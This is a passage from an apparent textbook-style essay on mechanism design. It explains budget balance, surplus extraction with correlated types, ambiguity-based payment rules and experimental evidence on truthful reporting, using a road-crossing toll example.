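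When the budget has to balance, a designer who wants the right order and will accept any payments that sum to zero has many acceptable outcomes for each pair of costs, and can choose among them according to people's beliefs. Requiring balance therefore doesn't always force the designer back to dominance, but a rule that collects everyone's beliefs about everyone else's beliefs is not the simple kind that Wilson had in mind.

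Another defence of dominance assumes that the designer doesn't know what people believe about each other and prepares for the worst case. Zhou (2025) finds that in votes between two alternatives without payments, such a designer can do no better than a dominant-strategy rule, in particular a generalised form of majority voting. When payments are possible, the best rules keep honesty optimal across the beliefs that the designer considers possible. This generalises an earlier result by Kim-Sau Chung and Jeffrey Ely. The defence is less compelling if the designer has some idea of what people believe and is willing to act on it.

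Many designers can estimate the distribution of costs from data. Suppose the officer has honest cost reports from 10,000 past drivers. With 95% probability, these reports will give the share of drivers below any given cost to within 1.4 percentage points. If the officer bases the charges on an estimate this accurate, no driver who knows the true distribution can gain more than about 2.7 cents by lying. To collect the reports, the officer could spend a few months setting the toll equal to the other driver's report, since honesty is then best whatever drivers believe.

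However, publishing the estimate helps only if the drivers accept it. In 1979, d'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet similarly suggested that people could agree on a class of beliefs after looking at preliminary evidence and ask the central agency to reject any announcement outside it. They also cite a case in which precise beliefs matter less, from Green, Kohlberg and Laffont's study of votes on a public project. Each voter believes that the others' values come independently from a normal distribution with mean zero. The agency charges payments that would by themselves make honesty a dominant strategy, then divides the money equally among all the voters. Because of these refunds, exact honesty is no longer the best report, but the best report approaches the truth as the number of voters grows.

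### Betting on the other driver's report

The officer has also assumed that a driver's own cost gives no information about the other driver's. D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet called this assumption very restrictive, because it implies that everybody knows exactly what everybody else believes. They thought it could be justified if people knew that the types had been drawn at random from a given distribution. But the assumption can fail when, for example, two drivers are caught in the same storm and are likely to be late together.

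Correlation of this kind helps the officer greatly. Suppose that waiting costs each driver either 20 cents (a relaxed driver) or 80 cents (a hurried one), with equal chances, and that two drivers who meet have the same cost two times in three. A driver who refuses to deal with the officer has to wait. The officer lets the driver with the higher report go first for a toll equal to the other's report, and tosses a coin if the reports are equal. Honesty is then a dominant strategy. A relaxed driver gains nothing compared with waiting, since the toll is at least the 20 cents that going first is worth to them. A hurried driver gains 60 cents on meeting a relaxed one, which happens one time in three, and nothing on meeting another hurried one, so the average gain is 20 cents. The driver keeps this gain because only the driver knows their own cost.

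The officer can take those 20 cents with a bet. Each driver receives 20 cents if the other driver reports a low cost and pays 40 cents if the other reports a high one. A relaxed driver expects to receive 20 cents two times in three and pay 40 cents one time in three, and so breaks even on average. A hurried driver faces the reverse odds and loses 20 cents on average. The bet depends only on the other driver's report, so lying cannot affect it and honesty remains a dominant strategy. Both types now expect what they would get by waiting, and the highway authority collects 60 cents per meeting, the entire value of going first.

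Cremer and McLean (1988), in *Full Extraction of the Surplus in Bayesian and Dominant Strategy Auctions*, worked out exactly when a seller can extract the full surplus. When honesty only has to be best on average, the condition is that no type's beliefs about the other bidders are a weighted average of the beliefs held by that bidder's other possible types. The seller can then find a bet on which, on average, one type breaks even and the bidder's other types all lose money. If one type's beliefs were a weighted average of the rest, its expected loss on any bet would be the same average of their losses, so it could not be zero while theirs were all positive.

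With finitely many types, almost every correlated distribution meets this condition, even if the correlation is weak. McAfee and Reny extended the result to infinitely many types in 1992. *Detectability, Duality, and Surplus Extraction* (2019) explains that in that case the designer can typically take virtually all of the surplus.

Bets can also replace the payment formula derived earlier. Before asking for reports, the officer offers each driver a choice between two bets. The relaxed bet, meant for relaxed drivers, pays $10 if the other driver also chooses it and costs $20 if the other driver chooses the hurried bet. The hurried bet is the mirror image. An honest driver breaks even on average, while a driver who picks the wrong bet loses $10 on average. Nobody will accept that loss to save a minute worth at most 80 cents, so the officer can use almost any decision rule, including one that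 sends the *less* hurried driver first. If the drivers' costs were independent, no payments could make honest reporting the best choice under such a rule.

These results made many economists uneasy. McAfee and Reny themselves wrote that the results raise doubts about how useful current mechanism design is for modelling institutions. If the officer can learn everybody's costs for free, private information is worth nothing to the people who have it, and auctions and negotiations don't seem to work that way.

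### Balanced payments with correlated types

When types are correlated, the expected-externality charge for a report r no longer equals the harm that a driver of type θ expects to do by reporting r. The charge averages the harm over the opponents that a driver of type r expects to meet, but a driver of type θ expects different opponents.

D'Aspremont and Gérard-Varet nevertheless found balanced payments for many cases of correlation with finitely many types. Their *compatibility condition* concerns the evidence that lies leave behind. For each agent i, choose a weight λᵢ(θᵢ, a), zero or positive, for each pair of different types, and calculate

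Σₐ λᵢ(θᵢ, a)[pᵢ(θ₋ᵢ | θᵢ) − pᵢ(θ₋ᵢ | a)],

where pᵢ(θ₋ᵢ | a) is the probability that type a of agent i gives to the others' types θ₋ᵢ. The condition holds if no choice of weights makes this sum the same for every agent at every combination of types, except when it is always zero. Roughly speaking, if everybody's lies made the same combinations of reports more likely, the only deterrent would be to take money from everyone whenever those combinations came up, and the payments would not balance. If the lies leave different traces, the designer can move money from the likely liar to the others. With independent types, the brackets are all zero and the condition holds automatically.

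In one example, two people have correlated beliefs. The first thinks the second is unusually unlikely to be of a certain type, but a second person of that type thinks the first person's type is unusually likely. These beliefs can't come from a common prior, because any association between two types under a shared distribution runs in the same direction for both people.

d’Aspremont, Crémer and Gérard-Varet (2004), in *Balanced Bayesian Mechanisms*, explain why the example had to be so odd. They look for conditions on beliefs under which a designer can turn *any* Bayesian incentive compatible mechanism into one that balances its budget without changing its decisions. The exact requirement, which they call condition C, is that for any sum of money that depends on everybody's types, there is a way to share it out that gives nobody a reason to lie. To balance a mechanism, the designer adds up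 what it collects for each combination of reports and shares that out. Groves payments always exist for efficient decisions, so condition C is enough for an efficient, truthful and balanced rule. With two people and a common prior, the condition holds only if their types are independent. With three or more, and finitely many types, it holds for nearly all distributions.

The number of people matters because adding a third person can keep all the money within the group while honesty remains dominant. In the storm example, the tolls average 40 cents per meeting before any bets. Suppose a café owner by the road, who knows nothing special about the drivers, buys the right to collect the tolls for 40 cents, which the drivers split. Each driver gets a fixed 20 cents, so honesty remains dominant, and the owner breaks even on average.

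More generally, one person whose type gives no information about the others is enough. That person receives whatever the mechanism collects and pays out the average amount that their own report would lead them to expect. The others divide this payment. But the drivers can cheat the café owner. If two hurried drivers agree to report 20 cents each, the owner collects 20 cents instead of 80.

Correlation helps in another way when there are at least three people. The economist Masaki Aoyagi gave a condition in 1998 that requires a pair of people, say Gus and Hana, where each of Gus's types has different beliefs about everyone apart from himself and Hana. The designer can then give Gus all the money that the mechanism collects. This tempts him to lie, so he must also bet against Hana on the report of a third person, Ivo. If the stakes are high enough, Gus does best to be honest. Hana and Ivo can't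 change what they receive from the bet by changing their own reports, so it gives them no new reason to lie. The payments still balance because the bet only moves money between Gus and Hana. D'Aspremont and colleagues show that their condition covers every case that Aoyagi's does, and more.

They also treat inefficient decision rules, which may matter when participants represent others whose interests they don't fully share. A designer can support every decision rule with balanced payments if and only if some balanced set of bets makes honesty *strictly* best for everyone. The designer then scales up the bets until they outweigh any reason to influence the decision.

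These results do not guarantee that people will take part once they know their own types. They do allow for people who sign up beforehand. Examples from d'Aspremont and colleagues include agreements to reduce pollution, joint research ventures and contracts between firms and their suppliers, where the parties may well know equally little when they sign.

### What goes wrong with the bets

The stakes grow quickly as the correlation weakens. If the two drivers have the same cost 51 per cent of the time instead of two-thirds, a hurried driver's average gain from the toll is 29.4 cents. A rule that takes this gain away has to pay each driver about $7.20 when the other reports a low cost and charge about $7.50 when the other reports a high one. At 50.1 per cent, both amounts are about $75. The bets also have to match the drivers' beliefs very closely. At 51 per cent, a relaxed driver who believes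 the odds are even expects to lose about 15 cents and refuses to take part.

People who dislike risk will want compensation for taking such bets. Their dislike hardly matters when the half-square charge moves a few cents, but it matters a great deal when the bets are many times larger than the minute at stake. Some people also can't pay, or can refuse to take part. Even in the storm example, where the stakes are modest, a relaxed driver who meets a hurried one has to wait and also pay 40 cents. In other cases, the designer can only impose burdens such as waiting time instead of charging money. Sato and Shirakawa (2026) point out in *Allocating Common-Value Goods* that the bets generally require the designer to give people money as well as take it from them, and nobody can hand out negative waiting time.

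Collusion is perhaps the most obvious danger, because the bets make each person's income depend on somebody else's report. When two hurried drivers meet in the storm and report honestly, one pays an 80-cent toll and each pays 40 cents on their bet, for a total of $1.60. If both report a low cost, one pays a 20-cent toll and each receives 20 cents on their bet, so together they gain 20 cents. One of them waits a minute in either case, so the agreement is worth $1.80 to them.

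Neeman (2004), in *The relevance of private information in mechanism design*, reports Jacques Robert's finding that when bidders in an auction are risk-averse or have limited means, the seller's profit changes smoothly as the correlation fades. A seller facing almost independent bidders therefore cannot capture all their gains. Laffont and Martimort (2000), in *Mechanism Design with Collusion and Correlation*, find that outcomes for a public good also change smoothly when people can make secret side agreements. The designer must then accept some inefficiency, which disappears only as the correlation becomes almost perfect.

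Neeman's own objection applies even to people who are indifferent to risk, can pay any sum and never collude. The bets reveal what people believe, so they take the surplus only if a person's beliefs reveal how much that person is willing to pay. Suppose that a few relaxed drivers have listened to the traffic news and therefore expect to meet hurried ones. They have the costs of a relaxed type and the beliefs of a hurried type. Under the bets from the storm example, they each expect to lose 20 cents and get nothing in return. To keep them, the officer has to remove the 20-cent charge on people with those beliefs. No bet can separate people with the same beliefs, so hurried drivers also get back their 20 cents.

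If well-informed relaxed drivers are very rare, the officer can let them refuse and lose little. Neeman shows that the inefficiency goes to zero as their share of the population does. If their share stays fixed, the problem gets worse as more people take part. In Neeman's example, a group decides whether to pay for a public good, and anyone may refuse to contribute. The probability of providing the good falls to zero as the group grows.

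Theorists have disagreed about how common such types are. Heifetz and Neeman (2006), in *On the Generic (Im)Possibility of Full Surplus Extraction in Mechanism Design*, argue that earlier work found full extraction to be typical because it considered only priors with a fixed, finite number of types. A mixture of two such priors can have more types and so fall outside that family. If mixtures are included, a typical prior doesn't allow full extraction, because mixing in even a small share of a population that contains a well-informed relaxed driver adds such a driver to the mixture.

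*Beliefs, Payoffs, Information* finds that the reverse is typical when people form beliefs about a rich enough set of things by conditioning on their information. It uses a different mathematical measure of what is typical, and neither measure shows how common either case is among real people. It seems easy to imagine two people who expect the same of others but want different things, so a designer would need a good reason to assume that no such pair exists.

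Beliefs may also be too vague to bet on. *Uncertainty and Robustness of Surplus Extraction* (2018) gives each type a set of possible beliefs instead of one. Full extraction then requires a set-based version of Crémer and McLean's condition, which fails once the sets are large enough.

### People who fear the worst

In one standard model, a driver with vague beliefs considers every belief that seems possible, finds each report's lowest expected payoff across those beliefs, and picks the report for which that payoff is highest. Economists call such people *maxmin* agents.

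Wolitzky studied trade between a maxmin buyer and a maxmin seller who each know little about the other's value except its average and range. This can happen if both start from the same prior but neither knows what the other may have learned since. In this setting, Myerson and Satterthwaite's impossibility theorem sometimes fails.

Suppose a road sign at the crossing gives the northbound driver the right to go first. Each driver knows only that the other's cost is between 0 and 1 dollar and averages 50 cents. The officer proposes that they swap places at a price of 50 cents. If one driver refuses but a swap would be worthwhile, they swap at the value that driver reported. Wolitzky calls this a *reference rule*. If the northbound driver's cost is 30 cents and the southbound driver's is 60, they swap at 50 cents. If the costs are 60 and 90 cents, the northbound driver refuses 50 cents and they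 swap at 60. Every worthwhile swap takes place, the payments balance and nobody loses.

If a northbound driver with a cost of 30 cents claims 60 to get a higher price, the worst case is a gain of nothing. The southbound driver's cost could be exactly 50 cents every time, which fits everything the northbound driver knows, and a claim of 60 would then never lead to a swap. An honest report gains about 5.7 cents on average even in its worst case, where the southbound driver's cost is a dollar two times in seven and 30 cents otherwise.

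A northbound driver with a cost of 60 cents has a worst case of zero whether honest or lying, and so has no positive reason to be honest. If the same driver believed that southbound costs were spread evenly between 0 and 1 dollar, claiming 80 cents would bring an average gain of 4 cents.

A reference rule works whenever the average buyer doesn't value the object more than the average seller does. When the average buyer does value it more, Wolitzky uses a different rule that gives each trader a share of the gain that depends only on that trader's own type. A trader who lies to get a better price has to fear that the other trader's value will more often rule out a deal, and the shares are set so that this fear exactly offsets the better price. The budget balances as long as the two shares never add up to more than the gain.

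With values between 0 and 1, an average of c for the seller and an average of v for the buyer, efficient trade is possible if and only if

(c/(1 − c)) ln(1/c) + ((1 − v)/v) ln(1/(1 − v)) ≥ 1.

It is possible if northbound drivers average 30 cents and southbound drivers 70, but not if they average 25 and 75. The theorem therefore holds again when the average gain from trade is large.

The result depends on how vague the traders' beliefs are. Wolitzky cites work by Luciano De Castro and Nicholas Yannelis in which beliefs are completely unrestricted and efficient trade is always possible, because traders who fear the worst are certain that they won't trade at all and so don't mind telling the truth. Bose and Mutuswami (2012), in *Bilateral Bargaining in an Ambiguous Environment*, add only a little vagueness to the setting of Myerson and Satterthwaite and get almost efficient trade. According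 to Wolitzky, their approach uses mechanisms with several stages and traders who cannot commit to a plan. These traders may change their minds between stages about which case is the worst, and the mechanism exploits this.

### Leaving the payment rule vague

A designer can also make people's beliefs vague on purpose. Odahara (2026), in *Exact Budget Balance via Payment-Rule Ambiguity*, starts from any mechanism that makes honesty a dominant strategy and never runs a deficit, then balances its budget by not telling people which of several payment rules will apply.

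At the crossing, the starting point is the toll equal to the other driver's report, which normally goes to the highway authority. The officer posts two rules before the drivers report:

- Under rule A, the toll applies only if the northbound driver goes first, and the southbound driver receives it.
- Under rule B, the toll applies only if the southbound driver goes first, and the northbound driver receives it.

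After the reports are in, an outside event that nobody can influence decides which rule applies. The officer announces in advance how the event selects the rule but gives no probabilities.

Both rules balance. Rule A is always worse for the northbound driver, who pays the full toll for going first and receives nothing for waiting, as under the original toll. Rule B is always worse for the southbound driver in the same way. A driver who assumes the worse rule will apply therefore judges every report as if the original toll were in force, so honesty is best whatever the other driver reports. The two rules also work for more than two people if the designer divides them into two groups in advance and makes each rule the worse one for a different group. Odahara proves that two rules are always enough, and that with rules of this kind, one is not enough when there is money to hand back.

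The drivers must not know the odds. If they all knew that each rule would apply half the time, each would care about the average of the two payments. Since both rules balance, those averages would sum to zero, so they could not equal the original tolls. In principle, even slight doubt about the odds is enough to balance the budget, but the payments have to grow as the doubt shrinks. Suppose the northbound driver goes first, the original toll is 50 cents, and the drivers know that each rule will apply at least 40 per cent of the time. The northbound driver has to pay $1.50 under one rule and receive $1 under the other. If people know that every rule has some minimum chance of applying, no version of the scheme can also guarantee that nobody loses under the rule finally chosen.

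An honest report also stops being the best choice for anyone who doesn't focus entirely on the worst case. A driver who thinks the two rules equally likely expects the same average payments as under Wang and colleagues' rule for two drivers, and so has the same reason to exaggerate. If the driver's cost is 50 cents, the best report is about 67 cents. Odahara shows that a designer who knows how people weigh the worst case against the best can adjust the payments for them, provided that the worst case gets more than 1/n of the weight when there are n people. With two drivers, that is more than half. The payments again become enormous near this limit.

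People may also learn the odds if the same event picks the rule day after day, or take out insurance against the bad rule. Odahara therefore recommends the method mainly for one-off or irregular settlements in which the operator is not allowed to keep any money. If the operator can keep some, an older method by Ruggiero Cavallo is safer. It pays each person a refund based only on the others' reports, so honest reporting is best whatever people believe and however they feel about risk. In an auction with bids of 9, 6 and 1, it returns 2.67 of the 6 that the winner pays, and the operator keeps the rest.

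## Whether people report truthfully: experiments and market data

Under the half-square rule, a driver at the crossing who misstates their cost by ten cents loses half a cent on average. Real drivers may not notice such a small penalty, and nobody can check their reports. In the laboratory, economists can assign each subject a value, pay them based on it, and compare it with their report.

People may report falsely because they don't understand the rule or because they have too little to gain from working out the best report. A false report can also be their best choice if they expect others to behave differently from what the designer assumed. Clearer explanations or higher stakes may fix confusion or carelessness, but neither helps much when people's beliefs about each other differ from the designer's assumptions.

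### Expected-externality payments against a vote

Hoffmann and Renes (2021), in *Flip a coin or vote?*, tested expected-externality payments on 150 subjects, mostly undergraduates, at the University of Mannheim. Groups of three decided whether to carry out a project that could be worth a different amount to each member. Everybody knew the four possible values, which were equally likely, but each member knew only which one was theirs. Under the expected-externality rule, members reported one of the four values, and the project went ahead if the reports added up to more than zero. The other main rule was a majority vote.

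Hoffmann and Renes calculated what an average group would gain, based on how people with each value reported or voted. The table gives these gains as a share of what a group would gain by always making the efficient decision. If everyone reported honestly, the expected-externality rule would reach 100 per cent every time.

| Possible values (€) | Expected-externality payments | Majority vote | Majority vote in theory |
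|---|---|---|---|
| −3, −1, 1, 3 | 74% | 84% | 94% |
| −3, −1, 1, 7 | 88% | 84% | 86% |
| −7, −1, 1, 3 | 68% | 49% | 55% |
| −3, −2, −1, 7 | 89% | 68% | 62% |

Voting works badly when a few people care much more than the rest. If the values are −1, −1 and 7, for example, the majority rejects a project that would bring the group €5. With the values in the first row, a sincere vote never costs the group more than €1, and false reports lost it more than that. The groups' actual decisions show the same pattern, but less clearly. They were efficient 85 per cent of the time under the expected-externality rule and 77 per cent under voting, a difference that could just about be due to chance. Only the last version showed a clear difference, with 24 efficient decisions out of 26 against 16 out of 25.

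Reports with the wrong sign caused the largest losses. For example, someone who would lose €3 from the project might report a gain. Hoffmann and Renes added the version in the last row, where no two values have the same size, to check whether subjects were confusing −3 with 3. Subjects still reported wrong signs. People who stood to lose from the project made this error more often than people who stood to gain, who almost never did, so some of those who stood to lose apparently wanted the project to go ahead anyway.

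These reports did not pay. Given how the others actually behaved, the truth was a best report for every type, and usually the only one. With the values in the first row, though, the group lost only about 14 cents per person per round, and one round in 18 counted towards a subject's earnings, so the expected cost was less than a cent per round.

#### Which rule people choose

Before each decision, subjects chose between two rules, and the computer applied the choice of one randomly selected member. Before they knew their own values, most preferred either main rule to a coin toss or to having no project. They split almost evenly overall between the two main rules. With the values in the first row of the table, 64 per cent chose voting, according to a 2016 version of the study by Hoffmann and Renes. That goes against the theory, but voting did bring those groups more money. The payoffs from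 actual play predicted choices slightly better than the payoffs that honest reporting would have produced.

Choices changed once people knew their own values. Those who stood to lose mostly chose to have no project, and everyone with a value of −7 or −2 did so whenever they could, as the results in the earlier section on voluntary participation predict. When the alternative was a coin toss, most people still preferred a real decision rule whatever their value, although there was too little evidence to confirm this for every type.

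People who reported honestly were also more likely to choose the expected-externality rule when they had the option. The rule's results therefore come partly from groups in which an honest member had chosen it, so it might do worse if an authority imposed it on everyone.

*One Man, One Bid* describes a laboratory test of a similar rule. People buy votes at a cost that rises with the square of the number bought, and each gets back the average of what the others pay. With two people, the payments are the same as under the half-square rule. After trying both this rule and ordinary voting, subjects decided together which to use for the rest of the experiment, and they clearly favoured buying votes.

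### When honesty is best whatever others do

People often misreport even under rules that make honesty a dominant strategy, where their beliefs about others do not matter. This suggests that wrong beliefs are not the main problem. Greg Attiyeh, Robert Franciosi and Mark Isaac (2000) asked groups of five or ten people to report what a public project was worth to them, to the cent, between −10 and 10. According to Hoffmann and Renes, only about 10 per cent of the reports were exactly true, and one subject made most of those, but almost all the reports had the right sign. Hoffmann and Renes count the experiment as a test of the expected-externality rule, but Lopez, in *The Power of Weak Incentives*, classes the rule it used as a version of the VCG rule, which fits the 2000 paper's title, *Experiments with the Pivot Process for Providing Public Goods*.

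Lopez also cites experiments on second-price auctions, in which many subjects do not bid their true value, although doing so is again a dominant strategy. Double auctions, where buyers and sellers both name prices, usually give people a reason to shade their offers, yet they have repeatedly reached efficient outcomes in the laboratory since the 1960s.

One explanation is that a dominant strategy can be hard to recognise. In 2015 Shengwu Li proposed a stricter requirement, under which the worst result of the recommended strategy must be at least as good as the best result of any departure from it, judged from the point where the two first differ. The toll equal to the other driver's report fails this test. A driver of type 0.6 might have to wait after reporting honestly, but might go first for almost nothing after reporting 0.9, so the driver can see that honesty is best only by comparing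 the two reports case by case. The officer could instead raise a price slowly from zero until one driver gives up, and charge the other driver that price. A driver who stays in while the price is below their cost never does worse than by giving up at once. This gives the same outcome as the toll but makes the right choice much easier to see.

#### Drivers bidding for a fast lane

Brownstone, McBride and colleagues (2017), in *Experimental Studies for Traffic Incident Management*, tested VCG payments with students at the University of California, Irvine. In sessions of up to 39, subjects steered small squares along a simulated motorway with one fast lane and two free ones. The experimenters assigned each subject a true cost of between 10 cents and $3 per second of travel and deducted it from their earnings during the trip. Before each trip, subjects reported what a second of travel time was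 worth to them. The computer gave the fast lane to the drivers with the highest reports, and each of them usually paid for the delay imposed on the one driver who would otherwise have had the place.

In the first four rounds, reports were wrong by an average of 48 to 74 cents a second, depending on the session. Random guesses between zero and $3 would have been wrong by about a dollar. The instructions seem to have mattered, although each figure comes from a single session. The average error was 64 cents with brief instructions, and 71 and 74 cents in two sessions that explained the toll calculation in detail but not why honesty paid. Brownstone and colleagues suspect that subjects in those two sessions felt confident enough to try to beat the system. When the instructions explained the tolls, why honesty paid and what a value of time is, the average errors were 48 and 56 cents.

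Most of these errors were harmless, because a false report matters only if it puts someone in the wrong lane. If the fast lane goes to drivers who report more than $1.50, a driver whose true cost is $3 loses nothing by reporting $2. Brownstone and colleagues compared the total cost of delay with the lowest possible total:

| How drivers are assigned to lanes | Delay cost above the minimum |
|---|---|
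| No toll | 3% |
| Ordinary toll, distribution of costs known | 1.2% |
| Ordinary toll, average cost wrong by 10% | 1.7% |
| Ordinary toll, average cost wrong by 25% | 2.5% |
| Reported costs, full instructions | 1.3–1.5% |
| Reported costs, less complete instructions | 1.8–2.4% |

The figures for reported costs are from the first four rounds. When subjects received new costs partway through, the losses rose to between 1.9 and 3.5 per cent, and in some sessions tolls based on the reports did no better than no toll. The figures for ordinary tolls come from simulations in which every driver makes the right choice, so they probably overstate how well those tolls work. On the other hand, a real road authority could easily misjudge the average cost by 25 per cent.

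Only one kind of lie could benefit the students. Drivers in the free lanes paid nothing, so a driver with a low cost could sometimes gain by overstating it, because this might move someone else into the fast lane and leave the free lanes less crowded. Such opportunities were rare, and hardly any students took them. Drivers with high costs had no such reason to overstate, but did so just as often.

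Subjects were also slow to learn. Over the first four rounds, the average error fell by only 8 per cent and the extra delay cost by 12 per cent. Tolls and travel times also depended on other people's reports and on trouble changing lanes, so a driver who lied and had a good trip could easily conclude that lying had helped. When drivers heard earlier which lane to take, lane changes interfered less, and the extra delay cost fell by 30 per cent over the same number of rounds.

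In other sessions, the students used their own value of time and could leave the laboratory when they finished driving. Driving took about 40 minutes for someone who reported zero in every round and 10 minutes for someone who reported the maximum of $40 an hour. Average reports were between $8 and $12 an hour, which is plausible for students who earn about $15 an hour in such experiments. People with a deadline or something important to do later reported about $10 an hour more than people who had to stay until the end anyway.

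We can't tell how many of these reports were honest because we don't know the subjects' true values. Some reports looked odd, such as zero or well over $20 an hour. Fewer reports were extreme when the computer showed subjects what a higher or lower report would have brought them, which suggests that confusion caused some of them. The odd reports almost disappeared when subjects could pay extra to be nearly sure of getting the lane they wanted. Those subjects may have understood the rule well enough but, like Hana with her bus to catch, had preferences that can't be described by a single cost per minute.

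### A toll built from reports that earn nothing

Lopez, by contrast, removed the reward for honesty. In the experiment, 130 students at the University of Maryland played a driving game, usually in groups of 14. Each had an assigned value for making a trip and an assigned value of time, and chose in each of 30 rounds whether to drive on a road that slowed down as more people used it. In the main version, the subjects also reported their value of time. The computer set the toll equal to the cost of the delay one more car would cause, based on the values of time that drivers had reported. Lopez designed the rule for a large population, in which one person's report would barely change their own toll. The effect could be larger in a small group, so Lopez did not tell subjects exactly how the toll worked.

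Under the best fixed toll, which a planner could set only by knowing everybody's values, slightly fewer than 6 of the 14 people drove. Without a toll, an average of 10 drove, and the group got 66 per cent as much benefit as under the best fixed toll. With the toll based on reports, about 7 drove, and the group got 95 per cent as much.

The reports were far from accurate. Subjects reported the highest and lowest available values more than any others, and on average they understated their values. But the toll depended only on the average report among drivers, so individual errors partly cancelled out. Lopez had chosen the subjects' values so that a toll based on zero reports would bring no improvement, so the improvement came from reports that at least partly reflected the true values.

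In six further groups, Lopez drew the values at random instead of choosing them. Five of these groups achieved between 91 and 99 per cent of the greatest possible benefit. The sixth achieved 72 per cent because 4 of its 14 people had enough influence on the traffic to upset the calculation, which would not happen on a road with thousands of cars.

The payment scheme made honest reporting easier than it would be on a real road. Subjects earned points for making the better choice between driving and staying at home at the current toll, so a lower toll didn't increase their earnings. Real commuters pay the toll and would like it to be lower. One commuter could do little to lower it by misreporting, but a campaign urging everybody to report zero could lower it a lot.

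### When the reward itself discourages honesty

Some mechanisms depend on what people believe as well as what they value, such as the rules in the previous section that fit payments to beliefs. Economists measure beliefs with *scoring rules*, which reward a reported probability according to what then happens. *Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2022) studies one of the most popular, the *binarized scoring rule*, which pays in chances to win a prize.

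Their subjects, undergraduates at the University of Pittsburgh, learned the probability that a computer would select a red urn rather than a blue one, then reported how likely they thought red was. A report of q gave them a chance of 1 − (1 − q)² of winning $8 if the urn was red and 1 − q² if it was blue. If the probability of red is 80 per cent, a subject who reports it honestly wins 96 per cent of the time when the urn is red and 36 per cent when it is blue, or 84 per cent overall. A subject who reports 70 per cent wins 83 per cent of the time overall, so a lie of ten points lowers the chance of winning by one percentage point, an average loss of 8 cents. As under the half-square rule, the loss grows with the square of the lie.

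Under this rule, an honest report gives subjects the best chance of winning, even if they dislike risk and whatever anyone else reports. The experimenters knew the right answer because they had told subjects the probability. Yet when subjects could see the chances of winning that went with each report, they often reported a different probability, usually one closer to 50 per cent. *Belief Elicitation* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2020), a working-paper version of the study, found an error rate above 40 per cent, with only 15 per cent of participants consistently reporting the truth.

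To find out why, they changed what subjects knew and kept the payments the same:

- Some subjects had a calculator that combined the two chances of winning into one. They made fewer false reports and no longer leaned towards the middle, but many reports were still false.
- Some learned nothing about the size of the rewards. They made far fewer errors and showed no systematic bias, so they evidently understood what the question was.
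- Some started without this information and picked it up from feedback after each round. They were as honest as the uninformed group at first, and ended up making as many false reports as the people who had known the rewards all along.

In a further test, subjects chose from the list of prize chances with no mention of reporting a belief. A large majority did not pick the option with the best overall chance. They too chose options nearer the middle, which lower the chance of the prize a little if the likelier urn comes up and raise it a lot if the other one does.

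This kind of error can change the conclusions of other research. Danz and colleagues repeated a well-known study which found that men are more overconfident than women about how they rank in a contest, and that this helps explain why more men choose to compete. They reproduced both findings when subjects did not know the size of the rewards, but the reported gap in confidence disappeared when subjects knew it.

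In *Replication Report of "Belief Elicitation and Behavioral Incentive Compatibility"*, Agyeah, Samad and Drujano-Ochoa reanalysed the original data, adding no new subjects, and confirmed the bias towards the middle. Older studies cited by Danz and colleagues found that rules which reward honesty produce better answers than rules which don't, and that both do better than asking without payment. However, in a newer online comparison by Daniel Banko-Ferran, Valeria Burdea and Jonathan Woon, summarised in *Do We Need Complex Incentives for Belief Elicitation Online?*, the rules that reward honesty did not always produce better data than simply asking.

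### Telling the causes apart

*Evaluating Behavioral Incentive Compatibility* (Danz, Vesterlund and Wilson, 2024) distinguishes indirect tests of truthful reporting, which examine how people behave within a mechanism, from direct tests, which examine how they respond to its rewards alone. An indirect test by itself shows that people misreport but seldom why. Combined with a direct test and a few other changes, it can separate the causes.

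At the crossing, an experimenter could assign each subject a cost and have them play against a computer under the half-square rule. The subjects would know that the computer always reports honestly and that its costs are spread evenly between 0 and 1 dollar. Beliefs about other drivers could then not explain a false report. If people lied to human opponents but not to the computer, their beliefs about other people would be the likely reason.

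The experimenter could then replace the report with a menu. One line might charge 18 cents and carry a 40 per cent chance of waiting, which is what a report of 60 cents brings. People who choose the right line from the menu but misreport their cost when asked for it have not understood how reports lead to outcomes. For people who also choose the wrong line, explaining the reporting rule better won't help much.

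Finally, the experimenter could multiply all the amounts by ten. People who hadn't bothered to look for the best line should now do better. Those who dislike risk should choose a line meant for a higher cost however large the amounts are. The direction of the errors also helps distinguish the two causes, because carelessness should produce errors on both sides of the truth, while a dislike of risk should push them one way.

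None of the experiments above makes all of these changes. The urn experiment comes closest. It has no opponents to hold beliefs about, and its calculator and list of prize chances test for misunderstanding. But the prize is always $8, so it is unclear how many of the remaining errors people would still make for $800. In the Mannheim experiment, the truth was a best report given how people actually behaved, but Hoffmann and Renes could not observe what each person expected the others to do. The Irvine sessions show that instructions matter when beliefs should matter very little, although drivers might have taken more care if a wrong report had usually lowered their earnings.

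### Bargaining over used cars

Real traders have no assigned values, so researchers must infer their values from their behavior. Bradley Larsen's *The Efficiency of Real-World Bargaining* (2021) does this for wholesale used-car auctions in the United States. If the highest bid is below the seller's secret reserve price, the seller and the highest bidder can bargain by taking turns making offers. Larsen used about 270,000 of these auction and bargaining sequences to estimate bounds on the distributions of buyers' and sellers' values.

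Larsen then compared the results with the best that any balanced and voluntary rule could achieve, and found that real bargaining reached between 80 and 91 per cent of it. The remaining 9 to 20 per cent is a loss beyond the one that Myerson and Satterthwaite proved unavoidable.

The shortfall could occur even if the traders made no mistakes. As in Chatterjee and Samuelson's bargaining game, a seller can be right to ask for more than the car is worth to them, even though this sometimes loses the sale. A dealer who bargains over cars every week also has more practice and more at stake than a student in a one-hour experiment. Larsen's data make it possible to measure the value lost when deals fail, but not to tell whether a dealer followed a good strategy or misjudged the other side.
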